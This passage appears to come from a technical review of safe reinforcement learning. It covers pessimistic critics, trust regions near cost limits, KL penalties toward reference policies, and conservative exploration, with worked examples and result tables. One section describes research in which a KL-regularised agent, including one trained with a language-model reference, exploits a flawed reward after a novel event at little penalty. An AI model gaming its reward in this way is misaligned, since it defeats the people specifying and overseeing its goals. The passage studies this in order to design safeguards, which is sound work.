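Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, made a more direct comparison between an ordinary and a pessimistic critic. They also tested their own version, which concentrates its pessimism on actions that are both uncertain and costly. Their base algorithm, DDPG, has no trust region, so the results show what pessimism does without a KL limit. The table gives average cost and reward per episode:

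| Task | Cost, ordinary | Cost, pessimistic | Cost, selective | Reward, ordinary | Reward, pessimistic | Reward, selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.96 | 6.60 | 6.56 | 6.55 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 | 7.54 | 8.65 | 8.84 |
| CarButton1 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.01 | 5.12 | 5.48 | 6.38 |
| CarButton2 | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 | 2.48 | 6.45 | 7.69 |
| FetchReach | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.20 | 1.98 | −1.53 | 3.92 |
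| HalfCheetah | 0.32 | 2.71 | 0.20 | 3.19 | 4.13 | 3.76 |

Agents trained with the pessimistic critic had clearly higher costs than those trained with the ordinary one on the last three tasks, and slightly lower costs on CarGoal2 and CarButton1. Bethell and colleagues write that pessimistic critics lower both costs and reward, but in their table the reward is higher on four of the six tasks. The ranking on any one task is uncertain because the results vary widely. On HalfCheetah, for example, the pessimistic critic's cost has a standard deviation of 5.70. Still, training a critic to overestimate risk does not reliably make an agent safer.

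This may be because the policy learns from differences between predictions, so a critic that rates every action as dangerous gives it little indication of how to change. When each critic's predicted costs were compared with the true costs across the CarGoal2 map, the error in how predicted cost changed from place to place was 1.95 for the pessimistic critic, 0.58 for the ordinary one and 0.10 for the selective one. The pessimistic critic was best at separating safe areas from unsafe ones, but that would help a filter more than a policy update.

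Using several critics can also make the predictions pessimistic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains an ensemble of critics to predict whether the agent will stay safe over a fixed number of steps, and uses the most pessimistic predictions because a single critic can be overconfident in states with little data.

### Why cost predictions are too low

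Pessimism is needed because ordinary cost predictions tend to be too low. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain this bias in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*. When an agent exceeds its cost limit, it moves towards the actions with the lowest predicted cost, which are often those whose cost has been underestimated.

For example, let two actions both have a true cost of 10, and let each prediction independently be 2 too high or 2 too low with equal probability. The lower of the two predictions is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. Choosing the action with the lower prediction therefore underestimates the cost by 1 on average, even though each prediction is correct on average. The critic then uses this underestimate in its targets for earlier states, which spreads the error to their predictions.

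Gao and colleagues measured the bias in CPO and in the damped Lagrangian method by comparing predicted costs with the average cost over 1,000 actual episodes. Both methods consistently underestimated cost in every environment shown. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Spaan and Kooij, 2026) also names this bias as a cause of violations in methods that learn from older policies' data.

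### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues' remedy, called MICE, raises predicted costs only near states that have already proved unsafe. The agent stores every state in which its previous policy incurred a cost. When it later visits a state, it finds the ten nearest stored ones and adds an extra cost of

√ Σ 0.001/(distance² + 0.001)

before rescaling. A stored state at distance zero contributes 1 to the sum, and one at a distance of 0.1 contributes only 0.09, so the extra cost fades quickly. To save computing time, the agent measures distances after compressing each state with a random projection, which roughly preserves them.

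The weight of the extra cost rises when the critic's predictions are below the costs observed in recent episodes and falls when they are above. The weight is also multiplied by γⁿ at the nth update, so the extra cost eventually vanishes. CSC is designed to keep overestimating, whereas MICE is designed to end with an accurate prediction.

The trust region has an additional purpose here. The memory describes where the previous policy got into trouble, and this is useful only if the new policy visits similar states. After a large update, the robot might fall in new ways that resemble nothing in its memory. MICE therefore keeps the KL divergence of each update within δ, and its bound has the same structure as CSC's:

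J_C(π′) ≤ d_C − I + √(2δ)γε_C/(1−γ)²

I is the expected discounted sum of the extra costs, and it replaces Δ/(1−γ). The proof assumes this sum is the same under the old and new policies' state distributions, which is only approximately true even for small steps. Since costs cannot be negative, an I much above d_C would leave no acceptable policy. With the paper's limit of 25, γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the margin could therefore cancel the step-size term only if ε_C were below about 0.018. As the extra cost fades, I falls to zero and the bound returns to CPO's.

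The experiments covered four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit. Each method had six training runs of ten million steps. MICE greatly reduced violations and achieved returns similar to or better than the other methods, which included CUP and two designed to avoid violations entirely. On the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Its cost predictions moved close to the true values, whereas taking the higher of two critics' predictions removed only part of the bias.

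In another test, the researchers replaced the memory-based cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. Returns fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Like Bethell and colleagues' results, this suggests that the agent benefits from higher predictions in the right places rather than everywhere. All the methods used a trust region of 0.01, so these experiments don't show how much MICE depends on small steps.

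### Fewer failures, less data about failure

As an agent becomes safer, it fails less often, so its safety critic has fewer failures to learn from. The critic then becomes less accurate, which makes the policy less safe. Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) call this the safety paradox in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*.

They analyse a predictor of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps until the first violation. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of N, and let the agent average over K trials from the same state. The expected relative error is at most

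|ln γ|σ/√K + (ln γ)²σ²/γ^μ

With γ = 0.99 and K = 100, the error bound is 0.74 for a policy that fails after 100 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 50. If the mean and standard deviation both triple, the bound rises to about 46. The actual error may be far smaller, but the guarantee weakens quickly as failures become later and more variable.

They solve this by training a second policy that tries to violate the constraint. When more than 95% of the visited states appear safe, this second policy collects half of the data. A KL limit keeps it close to the main policy, so the agent can reweight the second policy's data without the weights collapsing towards zero. The method had the fewest violations on the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, with returns close to or above those of the best of the other methods. But the agent learns about failure by causing it, so the method is better suited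 to a simulator than to a robot that can break.

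## Trust regions that tighten near the safety limit

CPO uses the same δ at every update, however close the current policy is to its cost limit. In the example where the robot adjusts its stride and its crouch, δ = 0.01 lets one update change the predicted cost by at most 0.71. If the robot's cost is 10 below the limit, it could safely take a larger step. If its cost is only 0.1 below, a step in the wrong direction could raise the predicted cost by about seven times that margin.

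Let m be the margin, d_C − J_C(π). The cost gradient in the example has length 5, so a step in the worst direction raises the predicted cost by 5√(2δ). Keeping this increase within m requires δ ≤ m²/50, which is 0.02 for a margin of 1 and 0.0002 for a margin of 0.1. Only movement that raises the cost needs a shorter step, but shrinking the whole region would also slow harmless changes, such as crouching lower.

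CPO only rules out policies whose predicted cost exceeds the limit. It doesn't slow the agent's approach to that limit, so any underestimate of cost can lead to a violation. Newer methods slow the approach or prioritize reducing cost. This makes the agent more careful near the limit, but these methods still treat δ as a maximum, so the agent can't take larger steps when it is far from the limit.

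### C-TRPO's barrier

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, build the limit into the measure of distance. Their method, C-TRPO, replaces TRPO's average KL divergence with

D_C = E[KL] + β × [φ(m′) − φ(m) − φ′(m)(m′ − m)]

Here m′ is the new policy's margin and β sets the strength of the added barrier term. The function φ is convex, and its slope becomes infinite as the margin reaches zero. The bracket measures how far φ at the new margin lies above its tangent line at the old one. The agent maximises the surrogate subject to D_C ≤ δ, without a separate cost constraint. Since the bracket is never negative, C-TRPO's region lies inside TRPO's.

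The idealised method measures the distance from the old policy to the new one and uses the new policy's true cost. With φ(x) = x ln x, the bracket becomes m ln(m/m′) − m + m′. This grows without bound as m′ approaches zero, so a trust region of any finite radius contains only policies below the limit.

The practical algorithm has to use the predicted cost instead. It also reverses the order of the two policies, which changes the bracket to m′ ln(m′/m) − m′ + m. This version stays finite as the new margin m′ falls to zero. If the old margin m is 1 and the new one is 0.001, the idealised bracket is 5.9 and the practical one is 0.99. At a new margin of zero, the idealised bracket is infinite and the practical one is 1.

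The practical algorithm still excludes any policy whose predicted cost exceeds the limit, but once the old policy's margin is smaller than δ/β, the barrier no longer stops a step from landing on the limit. The alternative φ(x) = −ln x gives a divergence that is infinite at the limit, whichever order its arguments take. Milosevic and colleagues chose x ln x because it performed better in their experiments.

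### One C-TRPO update

C-TRPO computes its step as TRPO does, but replaces the Fisher matrix H with

H + (β/m) bbᵀ

where b is the gradient of the predicted cost. The added matrix shortens movement along b, and its effect grows as the margin shrinks. For the robot, with β = 1 and δ = 0.01, the updates are:

| Margin before the update | Gain in return, CPO | Rise in cost, CPO | Gain in return, C-TRPO | Rise in cost, C-TRPO |
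|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.41 | 0.42 | 1.36 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 0.42 | 1.22 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.42 | 1.14 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 1.24 | 0.10 | 1.13 | 0.0021 |

All the changes are predictions. At small margins, C-TRPO uses about 2% of the remaining margin per update. In the last row, CPO uses all of it, but the difference in return is only 0.11 because the robot can crouch lower to offset the cost of a longer stride.

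If the true cost in the last row is 0.05 higher than predicted, CPO's policy is 0.05 over the limit and C-TRPO's is still 0.048 below it. An error of 0.2 would put both over. C-TRPO's step in that row still has a KL divergence of almost 0.01. The barrier has turned the step sideways without shortening it, so the surrogate's error can be as large as before.

With x ln x, the strength of the barrier also depends on the units of cost. For the same β, counting each fall as 100 instead of 1 makes the barrier a hundred times stronger.

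### How far C-TRPO's guarantee extends

The paper's abstract describes constraint satisfaction as guaranteed throughout training. The supporting theorem covers a continuous version of the method, with infinitely small steps and exact gradients. If the first policy is safe, this version never leaves the safe set and converges to the best safe policy. In the example, once the margin m is small, the cost rises at a rate proportional to m, so the margin shrinks exponentially and never reaches zero.

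The proof also assumes that every policy visits every state and that the parametrisation can represent every policy, as a table with a separate entry for each state and action can. Milosevic and colleagues infer that accurate estimates and a small enough δ will keep the practical algorithm safe too, but they don't derive how small δ must be.

For finite steps, they prove a bound like CPO's:

J_C(π′) ≤ L_C(π′) + √(2δ_KL)γε_C/(1−γ)²

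Here δ_KL is the part of δ that remains for KL divergence after subtracting the barrier term. In the example with a margin of 1, the barrier uses about 2% of δ, which lowers the error allowance by only 1%. With γ = 0.99, the allowance is still nearly 1,400ε_C. C-TRPO improves the bound mainly by choosing a policy with a lower predicted cost. If the surrogate predicts no change in cost for a dangerous update, the barrier term is zero and the region is the same as TRPO's.

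The agent can therefore still cross the limit. If it does, it takes recovery steps like CPO's until the cost falls to 80% of the limit. This keeps it from switching back and forth at the boundary.

### C-TRPO on eight tasks

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. Four tasks required running below a speed limit, and four required navigating around hazards. They ran each method five times on each task, with ten million steps per run. "Total excess" adds up the amount by which the expected cost exceeded the limit at each update, so it measures safety during training. TRPO-Lag is TRPO with a learned cost penalty.

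| Task | Reward, CPO | Reward, TRPO-Lag | Reward, C-TRPO | Total excess, CPO | Total excess, TRPO-Lag | Total excess, C-TRPO | Final cost, C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,107 | 3,002 | 3,099 | 1,324 | 2,774 | 244 | 18.8 |
| Half-cheetah | 2,824 | 2,879 | 2,834 | 1,142 | 2,547 | 105 | 20.0 |
| Humanoid | 5,570 | 5,327 | 5,513 | 117 | 1,110 | 186 | 12.2 |
| Hopper | 1,696 | 701 | 1,669 | 3,568 | 6,076 | 1,056 | 20.4 |
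| Car Button | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 6,067 | 10,343 | 6,300 | 36.8 |
| Point Goal | 20.4 | 18.5 | 20.9 | 2,532 | 4,095 | 2,460 | 29.6 |
| Racecar Circle | 29.8 | 34.6 | 30.3 | 2,247 | 4,890 | 1,466 | 21.7 |
| Point Push | 0.7 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 2,701 | 2,828 | 2,626 | 27.1 |

C-TRPO's barrier helped most on three running tasks, Ant, Half-cheetah and Hopper, where its total excess was 70% to 91% lower than CPO's with almost no loss of reward. The two methods were within 4% of each other on three of the navigation tasks, and CPO had the smaller excess on Humanoid.

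On every task, C-TRPO exceeded the cost limit by less in total during training than TRPO-Lag did, which matters if the agent learns on a real machine. However, TRPO-Lag's final cost was within the benchmark's usual limit of 25 on seven tasks, compared with five for C-TRPO and three for CPO.

P3O, a simpler method that adds a cost penalty to PPO, had a smaller total excess than C-TRPO on Ant, Humanoid and Hopper, with nearly the same reward. But its reward was only 5.7 on Point Goal and 0.9 on Racecar Circle.

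C-TRPO differs from CPO in both its barrier and its delayed return to normal updates, so the researchers also tested each method with and without the delay. The delay reduced violations for both, but C-TRPO without it still had a smaller total excess than CPO with it, so the barrier also reduces the excess. In a test on Ant, adding noise to the cost estimates increased the total excess.

### Progress without a margin in SB-TRPO

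A barrier based on the margin does not work when the cost limit is zero, because the margin is then never positive. Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026) address this case in *SB-TRPO*. They argue that no collision is acceptable for a car, and that a positive limit mixes up the safety requirement with a training setting.

With a zero limit, CPO spends most of its time on recovery steps. These can lead the agent into a corner with no hazards and no reward, and any route out would temporarily raise the cost, which CPO forbids. SB-TRPO asks for less cost reduction at each update and uses the rest of the step to pursue reward:

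1. Find the step x_R in the trust region that most increases the predicted return.
2. Find the step x_C that most reduces the predicted cost.
3. Mix the two, giving x_C just enough weight to achieve a fixed share of its cost reduction, usually 75%.
4. Shorten the result until the measured KL divergence is within δ and the predicted cost has not risen.

In the robot example, x_R raises the cost by 0.42 and x_C lowers it by 0.71. Achieving 75% of that reduction requires a weight of 0.84 on x_C. The table compares the result with CPO's recovery step and with the best step that achieves the same cost reduction:

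| Update | Change in return | Change in cost | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO's recovery step | −0.85 | −0.71 | 0.01 |
| SB-TRPO's mixture | −0.49 | −0.53 | 0.0058 |
| Best step with the same cost reduction | +0.11 | −0.53 | 0.01 |

The mixture loses less return than CPO, but it leaves 42% of the KL allowance unused. The exact solution would use the full allowance and raise the return. Kanwar and colleagues give a formula for that solution but don't use it because computing it is often numerically unstable for large networks.

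A sufficiently small step in the mixed direction provably lowers the true cost whenever the cost gradient is nonzero. Such a step also doesn't lower the return if x_C alone would not lower the predicted return, a condition the robot example fails. The proof assumes exact gradients and doesn't establish how small the step must be.

SB-TRPO also has no measure of how close a safe policy is to becoming unsafe. Once the cost gradient is near zero, it uses the whole step to increase reward. On one task, policies that had reached almost zero cost sometimes became temporarily unsafe again.

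### Results with a limit of zero

Kanwar and colleagues trained each method five times for 20 million steps on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, using the hardest level for the navigation tasks. An episode counts as safe only if its cost is zero.

| Task | Safe episodes, CPO | Safe episodes, TRPO-Lag | Safe episodes, C-TRPO | Safe episodes, SB-TRPO | Reward, CPO | Reward, TRPO-Lag | Reward, C-TRPO | Reward, SB-TRPO |
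|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Push | 77% | 78% | 83% | 79% | −1.6 | −0.65 | −1.7 | 0.43 |
| Point Button | 76% | 62% | 76% | 47% | −3.2 | −0.72 | −2.3 | 1.9 |
| Point Goal | 86% | 79% | 88% | 68% | −1.5 | 0.11 | −2.5 | 2.4 |
| Car Push | 93% | 89% | 88% | 71% | −1.4 | −0.21 | −1.3 | 0.53 |
| Car Circle | 99% | 81% | 97% | 99% | 0.96 | 13 | 0.56 | 7.5 |
| Car Goal | 82% | 75% | 89% | 66% | −0.89 | 0.29 | −2.1 | 2.1 |
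| Hopper | 100% | 60% | 82% | 100% | 880 | 160 | 6.9 | 860 |
| Swimmer | 99% | 33% | 97% | 98% | −3.8 | 21 | −18 | 49 |

SB-TRPO was the only one of these four methods with a positive reward on every task. On most navigation tasks it was less safe as a result, and on Point Button more than half of its episodes had a violation. The CPO and C-TRPO agents were safer there but hardly attempted the task. None of the methods came close to eliminating violations on the five hardest tasks, so SB-TRPO doesn't meet the standard that motivated it.

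C-TRPO's reward on Hopper was 6.9 here, compared with 1,669 in its own paper. The benchmarks may differ in other ways, but the zero limit is a likely cause because it leaves the barrier no margin to act on. Kanwar and colleagues also measured the angle between each update and the reward gradient. For CPO and C-TRPO, the angle was mostly 90 degrees or more, so the updates did little or nothing to raise the return. For SB-TRPO on Car Circle, it was mostly 60 to 70 degrees.

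Some of SB-TRPO's safety comes from its use of returns from actual trials instead of critics, rather than from its update rule. The other methods kept their critics. Adding critics to SB-TRPO on Point Button raised the reward from 1.9 to 5.0, but it also raised the average cost from 15 to 36. Removing critics from CPO and C-TRPO had no clear effect.

Users can trade reward for safety fairly predictably by adjusting the required share of cost reduction. Raising it from 60% to 90% on Point Button and Car Goal made more episodes safe but lowered the reward, in a nearly linear trade-off.

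### Limiting the exploration shift in COX-Q

The methods so far explore by sampling from the policy they are training. An off-policy agent also learns from stored data, so it can act with a separate exploration policy. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) introduces COX-Q, in which the trust region limits how far the exploration policy may differ from the policy being trained.

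Both policies draw actions from bell curves with the same spread. The exploration policy shifts the centre of its curve towards actions that raise an optimistic estimate of the return. The original version of this idea, optimistic actor-critic, always shifts by the full distance that the KL limit allows. COX-Q first chooses the direction of the shift. If the predicted cost is within the safety limit, it follows the optimistic estimate of the return. Otherwise, it also considers cost and removes any part of the shift that would lower the estimated return or raise an optimistic estimate of the cost.

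COX-Q then sets the length of the shift from the slope of the predicted cost in that direction:

- If the predicted cost falls, the agent takes the full shift.
- If it rises and the current prediction is within the limit, the agent takes the full shift or the margin divided by the slope, whichever is smaller.
- If it rises and the prediction is already over the limit, the agent doesn't shift.

The rule also sets the shift to zero if the predicted cost is flat. According to the proof in the paper's appendix, this is stricter than necessary when there is a margin.

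Suppose the robot chooses a stride length from a bell curve centred on 0.50 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The KL divergence between two such curves is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, so a KL limit of δ = 0.02 allows a shift of 0.02 metres. Suppose also that the cost limit is 1, and that the predicted cost is 0.8 and rises by 20 per extra metre of stride. The full shift would raise the predicted cost to 1.2, which is over the limit. The largest shift that stays within the cost limit is the margin divided by the slope, 0.2/20 = 0.01 metres, so the robot moves the centre only to 0.51 metres and uses a quarter of the KL allowance. If the predicted cost were 0.5, the cost limit would allow a shift of 0.025 metres, and the robot would take the full 0.02.

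The rule controls the average stride but not individual strides, whose random variation is ten times as large as the permitted shift in the average. About one stride in six is more than a standard deviation longer than average, and the predicted cost of those strides is above 3. The average cost still meets the limit in this example because the longer and shorter strides balance out, but the rule wouldn't protect a robot that a single long stride could break.

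COX-Q can also adjust δ based on the cost of recently collected data. Li and colleagues intend exploration to use the available cost budget and shrink when the cost is too high, but their published formula would do the reverse.

### Tests of COX-Q

Li and colleagues ran every method with ten random seeds on four running tasks and five navigation tasks. On the running tasks, COX-Q kept the cost of data collection near or below the limit, while the baselines exceeded it on at least one task. A version with unrestricted optimistic exploration had higher training costs, which supports the step-length rule.

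On the navigation tasks, the rule made little difference. The agent underestimated costs early in training and exceeded the limit in both training and tests. Hazards rarely produced a cost signal, so Li and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck was cost estimation, not the exploration rule. C-TRPO's weaker navigation results may have the same cause.

Another experiment used simulated driving with a near-zero cost limit of 0.01. The next table shows the number of collisions and off-road events in training, then the number of collisions in 2,000 test drives. SACLag is an off-policy method with a learned cost penalty, and CAL adds more cautious cost estimates. ORAC explores optimistically without a limit on training costs.

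| Scenario | Training, SACLag | Training, CAL | Training, ORAC | Training, COX-Q | Test, SACLag | Test, CAL | Test, ORAC | Test, COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,570 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Intersection | 1,755 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| T-junction | 1,965 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |

COX-Q had about a third to half as many unsafe events in training as ORAC, and similar or fewer collisions in tests. ORAC also failed to finish 887 of the overtaking drives in time, whereas COX-Q failed only when it crashed or left the road. But CAL was safer than COX-Q during training in every scenario. Even restricted optimism made training less safe, though here it led to a safer final policy. Each method had only one training run per scenario, so small differences may be due to chance.

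### A size condition for several limits

A robot may have to satisfy several limits at once, and sometimes no policy in the trust region satisfies them all. For this case, Kim, Lee and Oh (2023), in *Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints*, use a recovery step that considers every limit together. It finds the smallest change that lowers the violated costs and keeps the others acceptable. Each cost must end up below its limit by a slack ζ.

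They prove that repeated recovery steps satisfy all the limits in a finite number of updates if δ is small enough. One condition is

√(2δ) × G ≤ ζ

where G is the largest length of a cost gradient near the limit, measured using the Fisher matrix. The left side is the most that one step can change a predicted cost, so this is the same condition as at the start of this section, with the slack in place of the margin. The robot's G is 5, so a slack of 0.1 requires δ ≤ 0.0002. Halving the slack divides the permitted δ by four. Kim and colleagues describe the relation as proportional, but their formula contains ζ².

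A second condition limits δ further if the cost gradients change quickly. The proof also assumes that every cost is a convex function of the policy's parameters, which is generally false for neural networks.

SDAC learns the whole distribution of costs so that it can limit more than the average. In its cautious setting, the mean plus 1.27 standard deviations must stay within the limit, which leaves a larger margin when costs vary more. Across four Safety Gym tasks with five runs each, this setting had 1.78 times fewer violations than the next-best method. When only the mean was constrained, SDAC exceeded the limit on the hardest task. On walking robots with three limits, SDAC satisfied all three in 1.93 times fewer steps than the next-best method.

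### Recovering from bad updates in CVPO

Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, split each update in two. Their method, CVPO, first computes the best action probabilities that meet the predicted cost limit and lie within a KL divergence of δ from the current policy. These have the form

π(a|s) × exp[(Q_R(s, a) − λQ_C(s, a))/η]

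rescaled to sum to one. Q_R and Q_C are the predicted return and cost after an action, λ is the price of cost, and η controls how far the probabilities move. The agent then trains its neural network to imitate them, within a second trust region.

The first stage has a solution only if some policy within δ meets the limit. Poor imitation can move the network away from such policies, and the second trust region limits how far it moves. Liu and colleagues use this trust region to derive a bound on the worst violation and a guarantee that the agent can recover after bad updates.

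A rough calculation shows how much this robustness slows learning. Let the second trust region have radius δ₂, and suppose N bad updates in a row all move the policy in the same direction. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so the policy's divergence from where it started is about N²δ₂. The first stage is guaranteed to reach the starting policy again only if N²δ₂ ≤ δ. Tolerating ten bad updates instead of one therefore requires a δ₂ a hundred times smaller, and so about ten times as many updates and ten times as much fresh data.

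## Staying close to a trusted policy, and filtering actions

The methods so far limit each update, but not how far the policy moves in total during training. An agent can instead measure its distance from a fixed, trusted policy. It can also keep its rewards close to those of a baseline policy, or switch to a safer action when its own choice looks too risky. These safeguards don't depend on small updates, but most need more knowledge at the start.

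### How small steps add up

By Pinsker's inequality, if δ = 0.01 in every state, the total variation between the old and new policies is at most about 0.07 at each update. Over 15 updates, these distances can add up to 1.06. Total variation never exceeds 1, so by then the limit no longer excludes any policy. The agent may still need more updates to make a large change. If every update goes as far as δ allows, the robot takes about 20 updates to raise its long-stride probability from 1% to 99%.

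A smaller δ only postpones the problem. With δ = 0.0001, the sum passes 1 after 142 updates, and Schulman and colleagues trained their simulated hopper for 200 updates.

Drift is harmless if the reward and the cost measure everything that matters. But if they omit something, such as wear on the robot's joints, the agent can move, even by small steps, to a gait that scores well but ruins the robot.

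### A penalty for leaving a reference policy

Language models face this problem because their reward often comes from a learned model of human preferences, which is most reliable for answers like those in its training data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the usual remedy, a penalty on the distance from a fixed reference policy:

maximise E[r(x, y) − β × KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is its score and β is the weight of the penalty. The reference, π_ref, is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. In practice, each token gets a penalty of β × (ln π − ln π_ref), and the score is added at the end of the answer. This penalty discourages large changes from the reference throughout training, whereas PPO's clip only discourages large changes within one update.

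The best policy under the penalty is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

This has the same form as the best update under a KL limit, except that the reference policy at the centre stays fixed. Suppose the robot's reference policy takes a long stride with probability 0.2, and a long stride is worth 10 more than a short step. The best probability of a long stride is then 0.40 with β = 10 and 0.9998 with β = 1, however many updates the agent makes.

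The best policy can be very sensitive to β. Suppose the reference policy gives one answer with a probability of one in a million, and that answer scores 1 while all others score 0. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the best policy's probability of giving that answer from 2% to 99.8%.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference as both a prior over language and a trust region. As with a KL limit, an answer that starts with zero probability keeps zero probability. Language models usually give every token some probability, so the penalty discourages strange answers but doesn't forbid them.

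*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) interprets the formula as a Bayesian update. The original model is the prior, the reward acts as evidence, and the trained model approximates the posterior. Without the penalty, maximising the reward would collapse the model's varied answers into a degenerate distribution.

### What a fixed reference gives up

If the best policy is far from the reference, the penalty keeps the agent from reaching it. *Scaling Up RL* reports that the penalty can come to dominate the training objective and shrink the updates. NVIDIA's researchers saw this even with a β of 0.0001, so they periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser.

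One such reset restored the model's coding scores after a sharp decline. Over the whole programme, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose by 14.7% in maths and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The researchers also changed the data, the rewards and the length of answers between stages, so the resets may account for only part of the gain.

Some other groups have dropped the penalty because models naturally move away from the reference as they learn to reason. The NVIDIA team argues that dropping it mostly suits models without earlier fine-tuning. Their starting model could already reason coherently, and the penalty helped keep its training stable and its answers varied.

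*Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) proposes a reference model that changes continuously. It makes minimal corrections to the policy's answers, so the constraint tightens when the answers get worse and relaxes when they improve. The trained policies earned much higher rewards and stayed stable, but they ended far from the original model. Both remedies therefore allow the drift that a fixed reference prevents.

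A different problem arises when the reference policy hardly varies its actions, because even small deviations from it then incur a large KL penalty. For Gaussian policies with equal variance, shifting the average action by 0.1 gives a KL divergence of 0.5 when the variance is 0.01, and 5 when it is 0.001. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this with a reference whose average action achieved 60% of the best performance. As the reference's variance shrank, the penalty and its gradients exploded, and learning slowed or stopped.

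### References that only imitate a trusted policy

The reference policy may itself be an imitation, such as a language model trained to predict what people write. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping a new policy close to an imitation doesn't guarantee that it stays close to what the imitated people would do.

Suppose the trusted robot never leaps and its imitation leaps 0.5% of the time. The KL divergence from the trusted policy to the imitation is only 0.005, so the imitation looks accurate. An agent that copies the imitation exactly incurs no penalty, yet the KL divergence from the agent's policy to the trusted policy is infinite.

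Their main theorem concerns situations that have never occurred before. One possible hypothesis is that the trusted people behave as usual until some new event, and from then on do whatever maximises the reward. Until the event happens, this hypothesis fits the record as well as the ordinary one, so an ideal Bayesian imitator cannot rule it out. The imitator gives it a weight of about 2^−n relative to the ordinary one, where n is the number of extra bits a program needs to describe it.

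An agent that switches to maximising the reward after the event has a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most n bits. If n is 20, this bound is about 14 in the natural units used here. With β = 0.1, the agent gives up at most 1.4 units of reward, however long it exploits a flaw in the reward.

More training data hardly helps, because new events that short programs can describe keep occurring. The length of the shortest program that describes a new event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

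Real language models are not ideal Bayesian imitators, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained an agent with Mixtral, an open language model, as its reference. Mixtral tended to give simple behaviours some probability, and the agent exploited this, with poor but not catastrophic results.

They propose a reference that asks for help when it is uncertain, but nobody can yet compute it at a useful scale. They also warn against limiting total variation instead of KL. With a total variation limit of 0.01, an agent could take a disastrous action 1% of the time even if the trusted policy never took it.

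### Keeping pace with a baseline

One form of conservative exploration limits how far the agent's performance can fall below a baseline policy's, rather than which actions it can take. The idea comes from bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly and its actions don't affect later states. Garcelon and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning by requiring that the agent's expected total reward fall below the baseline's by at most a set fraction, called the tolerance. They use expected rewards because even the best policy can earn less than the baseline through bad luck. The condition applies to the sequence of policies the agent has actually run, which the agent can evaluate from its data.

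Each trial with the baseline gait lets the robot take more risk later. Suppose the baseline covers 10 metres per trial, and the robot's total distance may fall at most 10% below what the baseline alone would have covered. After nine baseline trials, the robot has covered 90 metres. It can then try a gait that might cover nothing, because 90 metres is 90% of the 100 metres the baseline would have covered in ten trials.

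The budget is harder to manage when actions change the state. If an experiment leaves the robot in an awkward position, the baseline may perform worse than usual from there, so switching back to it may not restore the budget.

Garcelon and colleagues' algorithm, CUCRL2, plans optimistically by assuming the most favourable model of the environment that fits its data and finding the best policy for that model. Before running that policy, the agent makes a pessimistic estimate of its total reward so far and of what the new policy would add. If the estimate doesn't meet the condition, the agent runs the baseline instead.

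The regret, which is the total reward lost compared with the best policy, grows with the square root of time, as it does without the condition. But the proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state. A robot that can break violates this assumption, because no policy gets it out of the broken state.

In a test on a small inventory problem, the best policy earned 0.603 per step and the baseline 0.565. Over 100 runs, CUCRL2 met the condition at every tolerance tested. The version without a baseline often violated it in the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps, especially when the tolerance was small. A larger tolerance let CUCRL2 learn faster. The baseline was within about 7% of the best policy, so a cautious learner gave up little reward by following it.

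CUCRL2 needs a table of states and actions. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* applies the same condition to methods that optimise a policy directly.

### StepMix

A cumulative condition lets the agent save up good trials and spend the surplus on a very bad one. Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, rule this out by requiring the expected reward of every episode to stay above a fixed floor. Their algorithm, StepMix, chooses a policy for each episode as follows:

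1. Compute an optimistic policy from the data so far.
2. Construct candidates that follow the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy afterwards, for every h from zero to the length of the episode.
3. Make a pessimistic estimate of each candidate's expected reward.
4. Find the smallest h whose estimate is above the floor. If h is zero, run the optimistic policy.
5. Otherwise, mix this candidate with the slightly bolder one that leaves the baseline a step earlier.

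If no candidate passes, the agent runs the baseline. The weight on the bolder candidate is

ρ = (estimate for h − floor) / (estimate for h − estimate for h−1)

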